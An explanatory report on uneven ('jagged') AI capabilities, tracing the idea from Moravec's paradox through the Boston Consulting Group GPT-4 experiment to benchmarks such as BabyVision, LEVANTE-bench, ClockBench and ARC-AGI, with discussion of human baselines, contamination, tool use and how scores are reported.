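# Uneven capabilities in AI: expert-level skill alongside failure at tasks young children can do

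## What an uneven capability profile is

Large AI models do some things as well as human experts and fail at others that most people find trivial. In the summer of 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's strongest school students. A few months later, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer, told several leading chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. They answered that he should walk. The Indian Express, which reported both results, describes the question as close to a trick, but a child who understands that the car has to end up at the shop can answer it. Models that read images also did badly at first on BabyVision, a test of tasks that small children can do, such as following a line through a tangle or counting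 stacked blocks.

Researchers and developers usually call this pattern "jagged". "Uneven" means the same thing.

### Uneven compared with what

An uneven capability profile is a pattern of strengths and weaknesses across tasks that differs markedly from the human pattern. The comparison with people is part of the definition, because people are uneven too: most adults recognise a friend's face at once, and very few can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, therefore take the average of a group of people as their reference, and they point out that even such averages rise and fall from task to task. On their account a model whose scores rise and fall in the same places is smooth. So is a model that beats people by the same margin at every task, or trails them by the same margin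 at every task. (They measure the margin in standard deviations of the human scores, and the jaggedness index that they propose comes out at zero in both cases.)

Unevenness is therefore different from weakness. One system can be equally weak at every task, while another can become more uneven as it improves if the gains come where it was already strong.

Morris and colleagues call the concept "inherently anthropocentric", and by a human standard nearly every machine is uneven. A pocket calculator adds and multiplies far faster than an accountant but can do nothing else that an accountant does, which surprises nobody. The concept is more useful for systems that accept almost any request in plain language, because users assume that a system that solves olympiad problems can also count apples, an inference that works well for people. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, wrote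 in 2024 that human abilities, unlike those of AI systems, are "all highly correlated" and grow together from birth to adulthood. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* draws the same contrast between people, in whom skill at one task often predicts skill at similar ones, and current AI, in which it does not. That is probably too strong as a blanket statement, but the examples above show how badly the inference can go wrong.

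### From Moravec's observation to "jagged intelligence"

The observation is much older than language models. In the late 1960s, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, set out to connect a mechanical hand and a television camera to a computer so that it could build with children's blocks. The work took them and their students several years and hundreds of small programs. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, Minsky recalled that many everyday problems had turned out to be more complicated than the puzzles and games that adults consider hard. One was how to stop the machine from reusing blocks already in the tower. This is common sense to a person, and Minsky thought it seems so simple because "we're least aware of what our minds do best."

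Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known version of this observation in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that programmers could fairly easily bring computers up to an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that matching "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement was hard, perhaps impossible. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

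In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to computers that had until then only run reasoning programs. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, recalled the result as a shock. The reasoning programs worked about as well and as fast as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks and often failed completely, a performance he rated well below that of a six-month-old child. The gap remained two decades later. Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at the level of the world's top hundred players if someone typed in the moves, but the only robots available to move ordinary pieces on a board were complicated and unreliable. Moravec attributed the gap to evolution, because seeing and moving are far older skills than reasoning.

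His dividing line ran between reasoning on one side and perception and movement on the other. The line is much less clear for language models, which fail at some reasoning tasks and succeed at similar ones. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) introduced the word "jagged" for this pattern. It first circulated as a working paper in September 2023, and the peer-reviewed version, published in March 2026, changed the meaning slightly. The working paper defined the frontier by what AI can do, with some tasks inside it and others that seem about as difficult outside. The published version defines it by how AI assistance affects the user's work, which improves on one side and gets worse on the other.

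"Jagged intelligence" came a year later. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced it to a message Karpathy wrote on 25 July 2024. Karpathy wanted a word for the strange fact that the best language models can solve complex mathematical problems yet struggle with "some very dumb problems". His example was a model that gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the 2023 paper, replied with a link to that paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across the term before. In a 2025 interview, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, spoke of "artificial jagged intelligence".

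Karpathy's example, comparing two decimals, fits Moravec's paradox poorly. The task is arithmetic, and Moravec wrote in 1991 that ordinary computers were already a million times more powerful than people at it.

### The consulting experiment

The study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues remains the standard reference on how uneven AI capabilities affect users. It was an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4 (the April 2023 version of OpenAI's strongest model at the time), or with GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing prompts.

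About half of the consultants (385) had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and take it from first idea to launch in 18 tasks. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 could do useful work on such tasks from simple prompts. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and human graders rated their answers about 32% higher on average.

The other 373 received a business case like those the firm uses in job interviews. They had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the accompanying interview notes held details that changed the answer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had designed the case so that GPT-4, given the instructions and the material, would reach the wrong conclusion.

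| Group | Correct recommendation |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 with introduction to prompting | 60% |

Taken together, the two groups with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. (The paper's abstract gives this as "19% less likely"; as a relative fall it is nearer 23%.)

The consultants were familiar with cases like this one, their performance counted towards their bonuses, and they were free to ignore GPT-4's output, yet they did worse with it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that the position of the frontier is not obvious to users even in their own field. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary of the study, describes the danger as the lack of any clear signal about which side of the frontier a task is on. One reason may be that good prose, which might be some evidence of careful thought in a colleague,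 was not a sign of a correct answer here. Graders who did not know the correct answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent and persuasive than the others, even when the recommendations were wrong. The group that received the introduction to prompting did worst, although the difference between the two GPT-4 groups was significant only at the 10% level.

The study gives only indirect evidence about users' judgement, because its main outcome was the consultants' recommendation, not their estimate of how far to trust the tool. It included only one task outside the frontier, and the researchers designed that task to defeat GPT-4, so the 19-point difference doesn't measure how often consultants meet such tasks in ordinary work. The model is also long out of date, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that any given task may move inside the frontier when a new model appears.

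### How the models work

Most leading AI systems are multimodal models, which are language models that also take images, and sometimes sound or video, as input. At the core of each is a neural network, a program that passes lists of numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Adjustable numbers called parameters control that arithmetic. GPT-3, a text model from 2020, had about 175 billion parameters.

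Before the network can process text, software splits the text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called a vector. A word such as "strawberry" may therefore reach the model as two or three pieces rather than ten letters. The model then uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from The Yale Review, a sentence begins "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", and the model should give "deserved" a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. During training, an algorithm goes through enormous quantities of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. Specifically, training lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and this quantity does not depend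 on how hard people find a task.

To handle images, a language model needs an extra component called a vision encoder. In a common design, this is a second neural network that divides the picture into small square patches and turns them into vectors the language model can process alongside the words. The language model receives only these vectors, not the picture itself, so any answer it gives about a tangle of lines has to be worked out from them.

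A model trained only to predict the next token continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on conversations and on human preferences. Workers pick the best of several answers, and developers use these choices to make similar answers more likely.

Since late 2024, a further stage, training on verifiable rewards, has become central. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each answer, and reinforcement learning makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. In a review quoted by Simon Willison (2025), Karpathy wrote that models trained this way come to break problems into intermediate calculations and go back and forth between strategies. A longer copy of the review, *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), names OpenAI's o1 as the first such model and attributes most of the progress of 2025 to longer runs of this training on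 models of roughly unchanged size. Models that write out intermediate steps before they answer are called reasoning models. The method requires a reliable way to check answers, which is easy to find in mathematics and programming but much harder to find for tasks such as giving tactful advice.

Finally, a trained model can use tools. The software around it, called the harness, sets its prompts and memory, and may also run code that the model writes and return the output as further tokens. This matters a good deal for simple tasks. A model that is unreliable at comparing 9.11 with 9.9 can write a line of code that compares them, and a model that misreads a crowded picture can write a program that enlarges one corner of it. Scores with and without tools therefore measure two different systems. Morris and colleagues compare models without tools to people without tools, but note that tests of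 whole systems would reveal more about actual use.

### Benchmarks and human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed collection of test items with a rule for scoring them. GSM8K contains more than eight thousand elementary-school math word problems, and FrontierMath contains hundreds of math problems that range from undergraduate to research level. The score is usually the share of items that a model answers correctly. Judging whether a model is strong or weak compared with people also requires a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same test.

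Morris and colleagues give a small example using two Google models and two tests, AIME 2025 and ARC-AGI-1. AIME 2025 is an American mathematics competition with 15 questions. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples of coloured grids.

| Test | Human average | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (of 15) | 6.24 | 13.2 | 14.25 |
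| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 41% | 75% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had an uneven profile across these two tests, scoring far above the human average on AIME, the mathematics test, and well below it on ARC-AGI-1. How uneven the profile looks depends on which people the model is compared with. Morris and colleagues treat the AIME test-takers as experts, but not the ARC-AGI-1 test-takers. If ordinary adults had taken AIME, the model's lead would have been much larger. When a model does better than the average adult but worse than a specialist, the choice of baseline even determines whether the skill counts as a strength or a weakness.

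The visual deficit was gone by the next model generation, at least on this test and against this baseline. The mathematics score had almost no room left to rise, a problem called saturation, in which the best scores are so near the maximum that a test no longer separates models. Saturation also distorts a capability profile, because a nearly perfect score sets only a lower limit on ability. Two models with the same near-perfect score may differ greatly on harder problems.

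Contamination also distorts the profile. If test items, or close copies of them, were in the training data, a high score may reflect memory. The Yale Review cites a programming benchmark on which GPT-4 did exceptionally well on problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. Well-known human exams are presumably among the tests most likely to be contaminated, since copies and worked solutions are all over the web.

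Such examinations are also less suited to models because their designers assumed human candidates, who have not memorised large parts of the internet and who have many ordinary abilities that examiners don't need to check. A bar exam has no question about whether you need to bring your car to the repair shop, because every human candidate knows the answer. A model may not, so evaluators have to test it separately.

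## Tests taken from child development, and their results on newer models

Child psychology has many tests of abilities that examiners of adults take for granted. Infants can tell shapes apart and follow a moving object within their first months, and psychologists have spent decades working out how to measure such skills in children too young to talk. Several research groups have now adapted these tests, or written similar ones, for models that read images.

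### BabyVision

The test with the fullest record of later scores is BabyVision, from January 2026. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BabyVision*, wanted items that depend on looking and hardly at all on language or knowledge. They went through textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, and settled on 22 types of task in four groups:

- Fine-grained discrimination (8 types), such as finding the one figure that differs from its neighbours, or the shadow that fits a shape.
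- Visual tracking (5 types), which includes mazes, metro maps and tangled lines.
- Spatial perception (5 types), such as counting stacked blocks or choosing how an object looks from another side.
- Visual pattern recognition (4 types), which covers rotations, reflections, overlays and logical sequences.

For each type they picked four or five pictures by hand, about 100 in total, and then searched the web for similar ones, which produced around 4,000 candidates. They threw out pictures that contained a lot of text or required cultural knowledge. For each usable picture an annotator wrote a question, an answer and a worked solution. Two experts then checked every item independently, and an item stayed in the test only if both agreed on the answer and the reasoning. The finished test has 388 items, each with its own picture. Of these, 135 are multiple choice and 253 require the solver to supply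 the answer.

Chen and colleagues told every model to think about the question and then give a final answer in the same fixed format. Another model, Qwen3-Max, compared that answer with the correct one, and its grades matched those of human graders. The researchers set reasoning effort to the maximum where they could and averaged the results of three runs. Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, took the whole test.

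| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 388 items | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% | 14.2% |
| Count 3D blocks | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| 3D views | 93.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 19.8% |
| Lines observation | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% | 0% |
| Connect the lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% | 8.8% |
| Find the same | 80% | 14.7% | 8.8% | 5.9% |
| Logic patterns | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% | 19.1% |

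Claude's total was close to what blind guessing would score. If the multiple-choice items had four options each, guessing would get about 34 of them right, or nearly 9% of the test. The best model with downloadable parameters, a large version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, scored 22.2%.

The scores for single tasks are much less reliable than the totals, because a task type has about 18 items on average and one item is worth five or six percentage points. Two of Gemini's four group scores are also probably swapped in the paper's summary rows. The rows give it 46.2% on discrimination and 53.7% on spatial perception, but its scores average 53% on the eight discrimination tasks and 45% on the five spatial tasks.

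### Counting blocks and tracing lines

In a block-counting item, the test-taker sees a structure built from cubes, some of them hidden, and has to say how many it contains. A cube in the third layer must rest on two others, so a person can find the total by adding up the heights of the columns. The adults made no mistakes. Among the main models, Gemini scored highest, at 20.5%. One version of Qwen3-VL in the appendix reached 21.2%, though its scores varied widely between runs.

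The counting items require an exact answer, so a model that finds 14 cubes in a stack of 15 scores no better than one that guesses wildly. Gemini did far better (66.7%) at picking out the correct view of a structure from a given direction, which also requires some grasp of three dimensions. Chen and colleagues suspect that a model can partly solve the view items by applying geometric rules. The view items may also be easier because the model chooses from a few options instead of having to produce a number.

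One line-tracing item shows a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core, each joined by a winding line to one of three coloured bins. The cup belongs in the blue bin, the newspaper in the yellow and the apple core in the green. Gemini got the newspaper right but swapped the other two. Its written reasoning confidently described the cup's line as running down the left side, along the bottom and up to the green bin, but the line doesn't take that route. Chen and colleagues report that models often switch lines at a crossing in this way, and attribute the failures to the loss of visual detail that words cannot capture.

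Two of the task types require following lines through crossings. Gemini scored 83.3% on one and 13.2% on the other, where a much smaller open model, KimiVL-A3B, scored 24.6%. There are few items, but a 70-point difference is too large to be due to chance. Line tracing is therefore probably not a single ability in models, although a person who can do one of these tasks can usually do the other.

### How strong is the comparison with children?

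BabyVision is best known for its claim about children, which rests on a much smaller test. Chen and colleagues gave 20 of the items to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each age group, all from one school. Each group had one 45-minute class period. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* gives approximate values from the chart of results, and the last column below converts them into numbers of items.

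| Group or model | Approximate score | Items out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Age 12 | 88% | 17 to 18 |
| Age 6 | 65% | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 45% | 9 |
| Age 3 | 40% | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12% | 2 to 3 |
| Grok 4 | 5% | 1 |

Each item is worth five points, so Gemini's 20-point lag behind the six-year-olds is four items, and its lead over the three-year-olds is one. If the 20 items were a random sample from a larger pool, nine correct answers would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between roughly 26% and 66%. Running the model again doesn't narrow that range, because it adds no new items. Some of the error cancels out in the comparison with the children, since they answered the same questions. Twenty items also cannot cover all 22 task types, and all four models in the table did worse on the short test than on the full one, GPT-5.2 by about 14 points.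 The short version may have been harder for them.

Gemini's ranking between three-year-olds and six-year-olds is uncertain. The result for the weaker models is more certain, since GPT-5.2 solved about half as many items as the average three-year-old and Grok 4 solved about an eighth as many.

Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that even three-year-olds can solve such tasks "effortlessly", and The Decoder also describes them as easy for toddlers, but the three-year-olds got only about eight items out of 20. Adults with university degrees scored only 80% on finding identical figures and 77.8% on unfolding cubes. Many of the items are more like puzzles for schoolchildren than anything an infant can do, as might be expected from a test based on textbooks for children up to 12. BabyVision shows that the models of January 2026 were far worse than adults at simple visual puzzles, but it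 is weaker evidence that they lacked abilities toddlers have.

### A larger sample of children

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026), from a group based at Stanford University, offers a much better comparison. It uses 309,108 answers from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Germany and Canada, on tasks that psychologists had already checked for reliability and validity. Six of these tasks suited models: arithmetic, vocabulary, matching a sentence to a picture, completing a pattern in a 3×3 grid (matrix reasoning), stories about people's beliefs and feelings, and mental rotation. In mental rotation, the solver sees a shape and decides which of two others is the same shape turned round and which is its mirror image.

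Earlier tests were each narrower. According to Tan and colleagues, KiVA tested visual analogies and DevBench tested language, while Li and colleagues (2025) tested for core knowledge. The term comes from the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's hypothesis that humans are born with systems for representing objects, space, number and other agents. Tan and colleagues cite Li's study as evidence that multimodal models are weak at spatial tasks. They object that most such datasets exist only in English, few allow item-by-item comparison, and very few come from the same children doing several tasks. The last objection matters most for studying uneven capabilities. If one group of children took the vocabulary test and an abler group took the rotation test, a model could appear uneven only because the two groups differed in ability.

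The children in the new study didn't all see the same items, since the software chose easier or harder ones to suit each child. To place everyone on one scale, the researchers fitted a standard statistical model in which the probability that child *i* answers item *j* correctly is

P = e^(θᵢ − δⱼ) / (1 + e^(θᵢ − δⱼ)),

where θᵢ is the child's ability and δⱼ the item's difficulty. A child whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance, and one who is a unit above it succeeds about 73% of the time. (The versions they actually used also allow for lucky guesses.) From these values they could estimate how all the children would have done on every item, including those they never saw.

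Nineteen open models and three commercial ones (GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) answered each item at least ten times, with the answer options shuffled. The models did relatively well at vocabulary, sentences and arithmetic. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got all the arithmetic items retained for analysis right. Even the best models struggled with matrix reasoning, and all 22 scored near chance (50%) at mental rotation.

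Tan's group also tested whether the same tasks are hard for models and children, which is close to this report's definition of unevenness. Larger models resembled the children more in this respect than smaller ones did. But the commercial models resembled the children clearly less than random halves of the children resembled each other. The researchers attribute this difference mainly to the models' high vocabulary scores and very low rotation scores.

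Performance is also uneven within single tasks. In arithmetic, children were relatively better at addition and models at fractions, and the models had the most trouble with items that required counting objects in a picture. A single arithmetic score hides most of these differences. In rotation, children found flat shapes easier than solid ones, while the models did better on solid ones.

Finally, the group compared the wrong answers. For each item, they computed the divergence Σ d(k) log(d(k)/m(k)), where d(k) is the share of children who chose option k and m(k) is the share of a model's runs that did. The divergence is zero when the two patterns are identical. On arithmetic, sentences and the stories, large models most resembled the more able children, and the smallest models most resembled the less able ones, many of whom were younger. DevBench had found something similar. On vocabulary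 and matrix reasoning, the match varied from model to model and mostly did not depend on the children's ability. Describing a model as being at "the level of a six-year-old" therefore has some meaning for a small model doing arithmetic, but much less for a model's abilities as a whole.

### Competence and performance

A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability, or that the test prevented the model from using it. Linguists and psychologists call the underlying ability "competence" and what someone does on a given occasion "performance".

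Developmental psychologists know well that infants can fail a test partly because of how they have to answer. Young babies don't reach for a toy covered with a cloth, and Jean Piaget concluded that they don't yet understand that it still exists. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman instead measured how long babies looked at events, which requires no reaching. Five-month-olds looked longer when a screen seemed to pass through a hidden box, which suggests that babies had been failing the earlier test partly because they had to reach.

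A fair comparison between models and children would give both instructions they understand, some practice, a suitable way to answer, a clear view of the picture and enough time. The studies above only partly meet these conditions. A three-year-old can't read a BabyVision question, so an adult presumably read it aloud and may have explained it, while a model gets one standard prompt.

Before their main runs, Tan and colleagues tested how much the instructions affected scores. The smallest Qwen model's vocabulary score ranged from 48.2% to 84.1% depending only on the prompt. Its mental rotation score stayed between 59% and 60% across the prompts they report, so bad instructions are unlikely to explain that failure. Most of the models in this check were small, so larger ones may be less sensitive to the prompt.

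*ResVision* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that resizes each picture before a model receives it, choosing the scale from an estimate of how much fine detail the picture contains. The program adds nothing to the scene and takes no account of the question. With no other tools, it raised the BabyVision score of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, from 55.1% to 74.1%, and that of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next from 47.2% to 70.9%. This help seems fair, since a person who can't make out a small figure leans closer to the page. A large part of these two models' deficit therefore came from how the pictures were presented to them rather than from an inability to solve the puzzles.

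More reasoning also improved scores. With the resizing and a zoom tool in place, Kimi K3's score rose from 58.1% to 80.8% when Zhan and colleagues raised its reasoning effort from low to maximum. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next gained less, from 69.1% to 77.8%. These results raise a doubt about the rotation scores in the children's study, because Tan and colleagues shrank or stretched all images to 512 by 512 pixels and capped the commercial models at 2,048 tokens per answer. Nobody seems to have repeated the rotation task with larger images and a longer limit, so the near-chance result is established only for those models under those settings.

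In another experiment, Zhan and colleagues showed Qwen3.8-Flash-Next strips containing between 6 and 20 objects. A simple classifier trained on the output of the vision encoder recovered the right number for every test strip. The model never got the number right when a strip held more than ten objects, which is more than one for each visual token across the strip. The information had reached the model, but the model failed to use it. This is weaker evidence of hidden competence than it first appears, because the comparison breaks two of the conditions for fairness, this time against the model. The classifier had practised on 45 strips for each number and only had to choose among seven possible totals, while the model had no practice.

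A model may also get the right answer without the ability that the test is supposed to measure. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that models could score 42.9% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, without seeing the images. BabyVision tries to prevent this by keeping its questions short and rejecting pictures that depend on text or cultural knowledge.

### BabyVision scores during 2026

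Developers soon began to report BabyVision scores for new models, often both without tools and with Python code that the model writes. The table below combines figures from *Kimi K2.6*, Moonshot AI's information page for a model released in the first half of 2026, with figures that Alibaba's Qwen team published for Qwen3.8-27B in August.

| Model | Without code | With code | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
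| Kimi K2.5 | 36.5% | 40.5% | Moonshot AI |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.8% | 68.5% | Moonshot AI |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.7% | 80.2% | Moonshot AI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 38.4% | Moonshot AI |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.6% | 68.3% | Moonshot AI |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7% | 70.4% | Qwen |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 85.6% | Qwen |

Moonshot AI ran the three competitors with Python itself and took their scores without it from official reports.

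The gain from code ranges from 4 points for Kimi K2.5 to more than 30 for GPT-5.4. The two Kimi models make the most useful comparison because they share the same architecture. The newer one leads by 3 points without code and by 28 with it. Nearly all of its improvement on this test therefore came from using code better, but someone who looked only at the scores with code would conclude that Kimi's vision had improved greatly in one release.

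Scores without code rose later in the year. Qwen3.6-27B scored 28.9%, while its successor of the same size, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.7%. That is well above any January result but still 28 points below the adults' score.

The gap between models and adults on BabyVision is now small when the models can use Python. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, from the summer of 2026, lists 90.5% for Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 85.7% for Kimi K3 itself, 83.6% for GPT-5.5 and 81.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. The Opus 4.8 score is more than double what Opus 4.6 achieved with Python. The same table gives results with and without tools for several other visual tests, but only results with Python for BabyVision. Zhan and colleagues tested Kimi K3 in November with neither tools nor resizing, and it scored 55.1%, about 30 points lower than with Python. In the same runs GLM-5.3-Flash scored 40.5% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash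 33.5%, so capable models in late 2026 could still do worse without these aids than Gemini had done in January.

### What a score with code measures

If a model writes code that only enlarges one corner of a picture, the model still has to interpret what it sees. But the code might instead start at the plastic cup, follow pixels of the same colour until they end at a bin, and print the name of the bin. The program then does the visual tracking that the item was meant to test, and the model shows a different and arguably more impressive ability by working out how to solve the problem.

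There is a case for counting both. Chen and colleagues point out that people naturally trace a path or mark up the picture, and a child who solves a maze with a pencil is also using a tool. Someone who wants a system to read a wiring diagram doesn't care how it finds the right terminal. But a score achieved with code can be misleading as evidence of what the model will do in other settings. A robot that has to catch a falling cup has no time to write a program, and many chat products may not run code on an ordinary photograph unless the user asks.

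The published scores don't show which of the two kinds of help accounts for the gains, because they don't record what the programs did. Zhan and colleagues gave Kimi K3 a zoom tool with at most four calls per question, which on its own raised the BabyVision score only from 55.1% to 59.4%. The score reached 80.8% when they also resized the pictures and returned every enlarged detail together with the full image, so that the model could tell where the detail belonged. The model could also ask for the colour of particular pixels, so the help wasn't purely magnification. Moonshot AI reports 85.7% for the same model with Python. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but their similar scores suggest that a good part of what Python provides is a better look at the picture. If so, the scores without code understate what these models can see, and those with code overstate it by less than the example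 of the pixel-following program would suggest.

### Public items and unrepeated scores

BabyVision's questions and answers have been public since January 2026, and its pictures came from the open web, so later models may well have trained on some of them. Chen and colleagues also built 1,400 separate training items by much the same method, which shows that a developer could produce a lot of practice material without using the test itself. Employees of Alibaba and Moonshot AI helped to create the benchmark, and both companies now use it to present their models. None of this is evidence of cheating, but practice on similar puzzles would make the score a worse guide to general visual ability, much as coaching does for an IQ test.

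Qwen's figures give some reason for suspicion. From Qwen3.6-27B to Qwen3.8-27B, the BabyVision score without code rose by 37 points, while the score on RealWorldQA, a test of everyday photographs, rose by less than 2 points and the score on ERQA, a test for embodied intelligence, rose by 3. A broad improvement in vision should probably have raised the ERQA score more, since the older model scored 62.5% and had plenty of room to improve. Training aimed at puzzles like BabyVision's would produce this pattern, but so would a real gain in some skill, such as perceiving fine detail, that the other tests depend on less.

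Plain memorisation looks less likely, at least for the models that Zhan and colleagues tested, because a model that had simply stored the answers should not gain 19 or 24 points when the picture is resized. New items that the developers had never seen would be a much better check and would be inexpensive to make.

Most of the later scores come from the companies that sell the models, and only a few can be compared across sources. For Claude Opus 4.6 without code, Moonshot AI reports 14.8% and Qwen reports 12.6%. For Kimi K2.5, Moonshot AI reports 36.5%, while Wizwand's *Multimodal Perception on BabyVision*, a web page that collects published results, lists 33.3%. These differences of two or three points are small compared with the effects of code and resizing, so the developers' figures are probably about right for the conditions they describe.

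Other sites can easily drop those conditions when they copy the figures. In June 2026, LLM Stats, another site that collects results, ranked Kimi K2.6 as the best open model on BabyVision with a score of 0.685. The model used Python to get that score, but the site listed it only as "BabyVision". Without Python, the model scores 29 points lower.

Outsiders with suitable hardware can repeat the Qwen3.8-27B run on the 388 items, because the model's downloadable files include its vision encoder. They can't do the same with the larger Qwen3.8-Max, because its downloadable version accepts only text, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

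## Clocks, puzzles and games that most people can solve

BabyVision's tasks came from children's textbooks, but other researchers look for something that most adults can do and the best models can't, then build a test around it.

### Reading a clock

ClockBench is the simplest test of this kind. Its creator, Alek Safar, shows a model a picture of an analog clock and asks for the time. Further questions require the model to calculate with the time, shift the hands or convert to another time zone. When the test came out, The Decoder reported that models that read the clock correctly almost always got these further questions right too, so the difficulty lies in reading the time rather than calculating with it. Safar keeps the full set of clocks private so that developers can't train on it, and has published only a smaller version.

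An older leaderboard, on ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* page, puts people at 90.7% and the best model, a version of Qwen3-VL, at 39.4%. The models' scores are all multiples of 1/180 (39.4% is 71 clocks out of 180), which suggests that each clock counts as simply right or wrong, with no partial credit. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, used newer results. The best model, GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort, read 50.6% of the clocks correctly and people 90.1%, as Agarwal (2026) reported in *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time*. Claude Opus 4.6 came last. (The top score also circulates as 50.1%, but no whole number of clocks out of 180 gives that figure.)

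To read a clock, a reader has to find the hands, tell the short one from the long one, and turn two angles into a time. At *m* minutes past *h*, the minute hand is 6*m* degrees clockwise from the top and the hour hand is 30*h* + *m*/2 degrees. At 2:30, the minute hand is at 180 degrees and the hour hand is at 75. A reader who confuses the two will answer 6:12. The error is detectable because the hour hand would be at 186 degrees at 6:12, not 180, but a six-degree difference is easy to miss. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *It's Time to Get It Right* that models also have trouble with clocks in real scenes, and that confusing the hands is one of their typical errors.

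More reasoning did not help at first. On the older leaderboard, GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8% and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort only 11.1%, while the reasoning version of the leading Qwen model scored 14.4%, 25 points below the non-reasoning version. Zhan and colleagues later found the opposite on BabyVision. Perhaps a long chain of reasoning doesn't help, or even hurts, when it starts from a misread clock hand. The pattern didn't last, since the top model in the AI Index was running at high effort.

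Models may struggle to read clocks partly because their training data contain too few pictures of clocks set to different times, Fu, González and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*. They tested whether extra training could teach GPT-4.1 to tell the time, then tried different clocks to see whether it had learned the skill or only the patterns in its examples. They conclude that such models still have limited ability to generalise.

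No ClockBench score seems to have come out for the models of late 2026, but there is some indirect evidence that clock reading has improved. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026), a paper on programs that draw clocks, used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, together with a specialised clock reader, to judge whether the drawn clocks were readable. The researchers are unlikely to have chosen judges they expected to be wrong half the time, but their choice is much weaker evidence than a measured score.

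### Grid puzzles

The ARC-AGI tests have a much longer record. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first in 2019 with a paper that defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A good test by this definition uses tasks nobody has practised, so every puzzle has its own rule. The solver needs no language or specialised knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

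Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and then a new grid that the solver has to change in the same way. Here is a small invented example, in which R is a red square, G a grey one and a dot an empty cell:

```
Example 1           Example 2           Test
R . .     . . .     . R .     . . .     R . R     ? ? ?
. . .  →  . . .     . . .  →  . R .     . . .  →  ? ? ?
. . .     R . .     . G .     . G .     G . .     ? ? ?
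```

Example 1 fits at least three rules: red squares move down two cells, the whole grid turns upside down, or red squares fall until something stops them. In Example 2, the red square moves down only one cell and the grey one stays at the bottom, so of these rules only the third fits. In the test grid, the left-hand red square therefore falls one cell and lands on the grey square, while the right-hand one falls to the bottom.

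Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. People see coloured squares, but the models in ARC Prize's official tests receive rows of numbers, so the kind of weak vision that BabyVision measures is not the main reason they fail.

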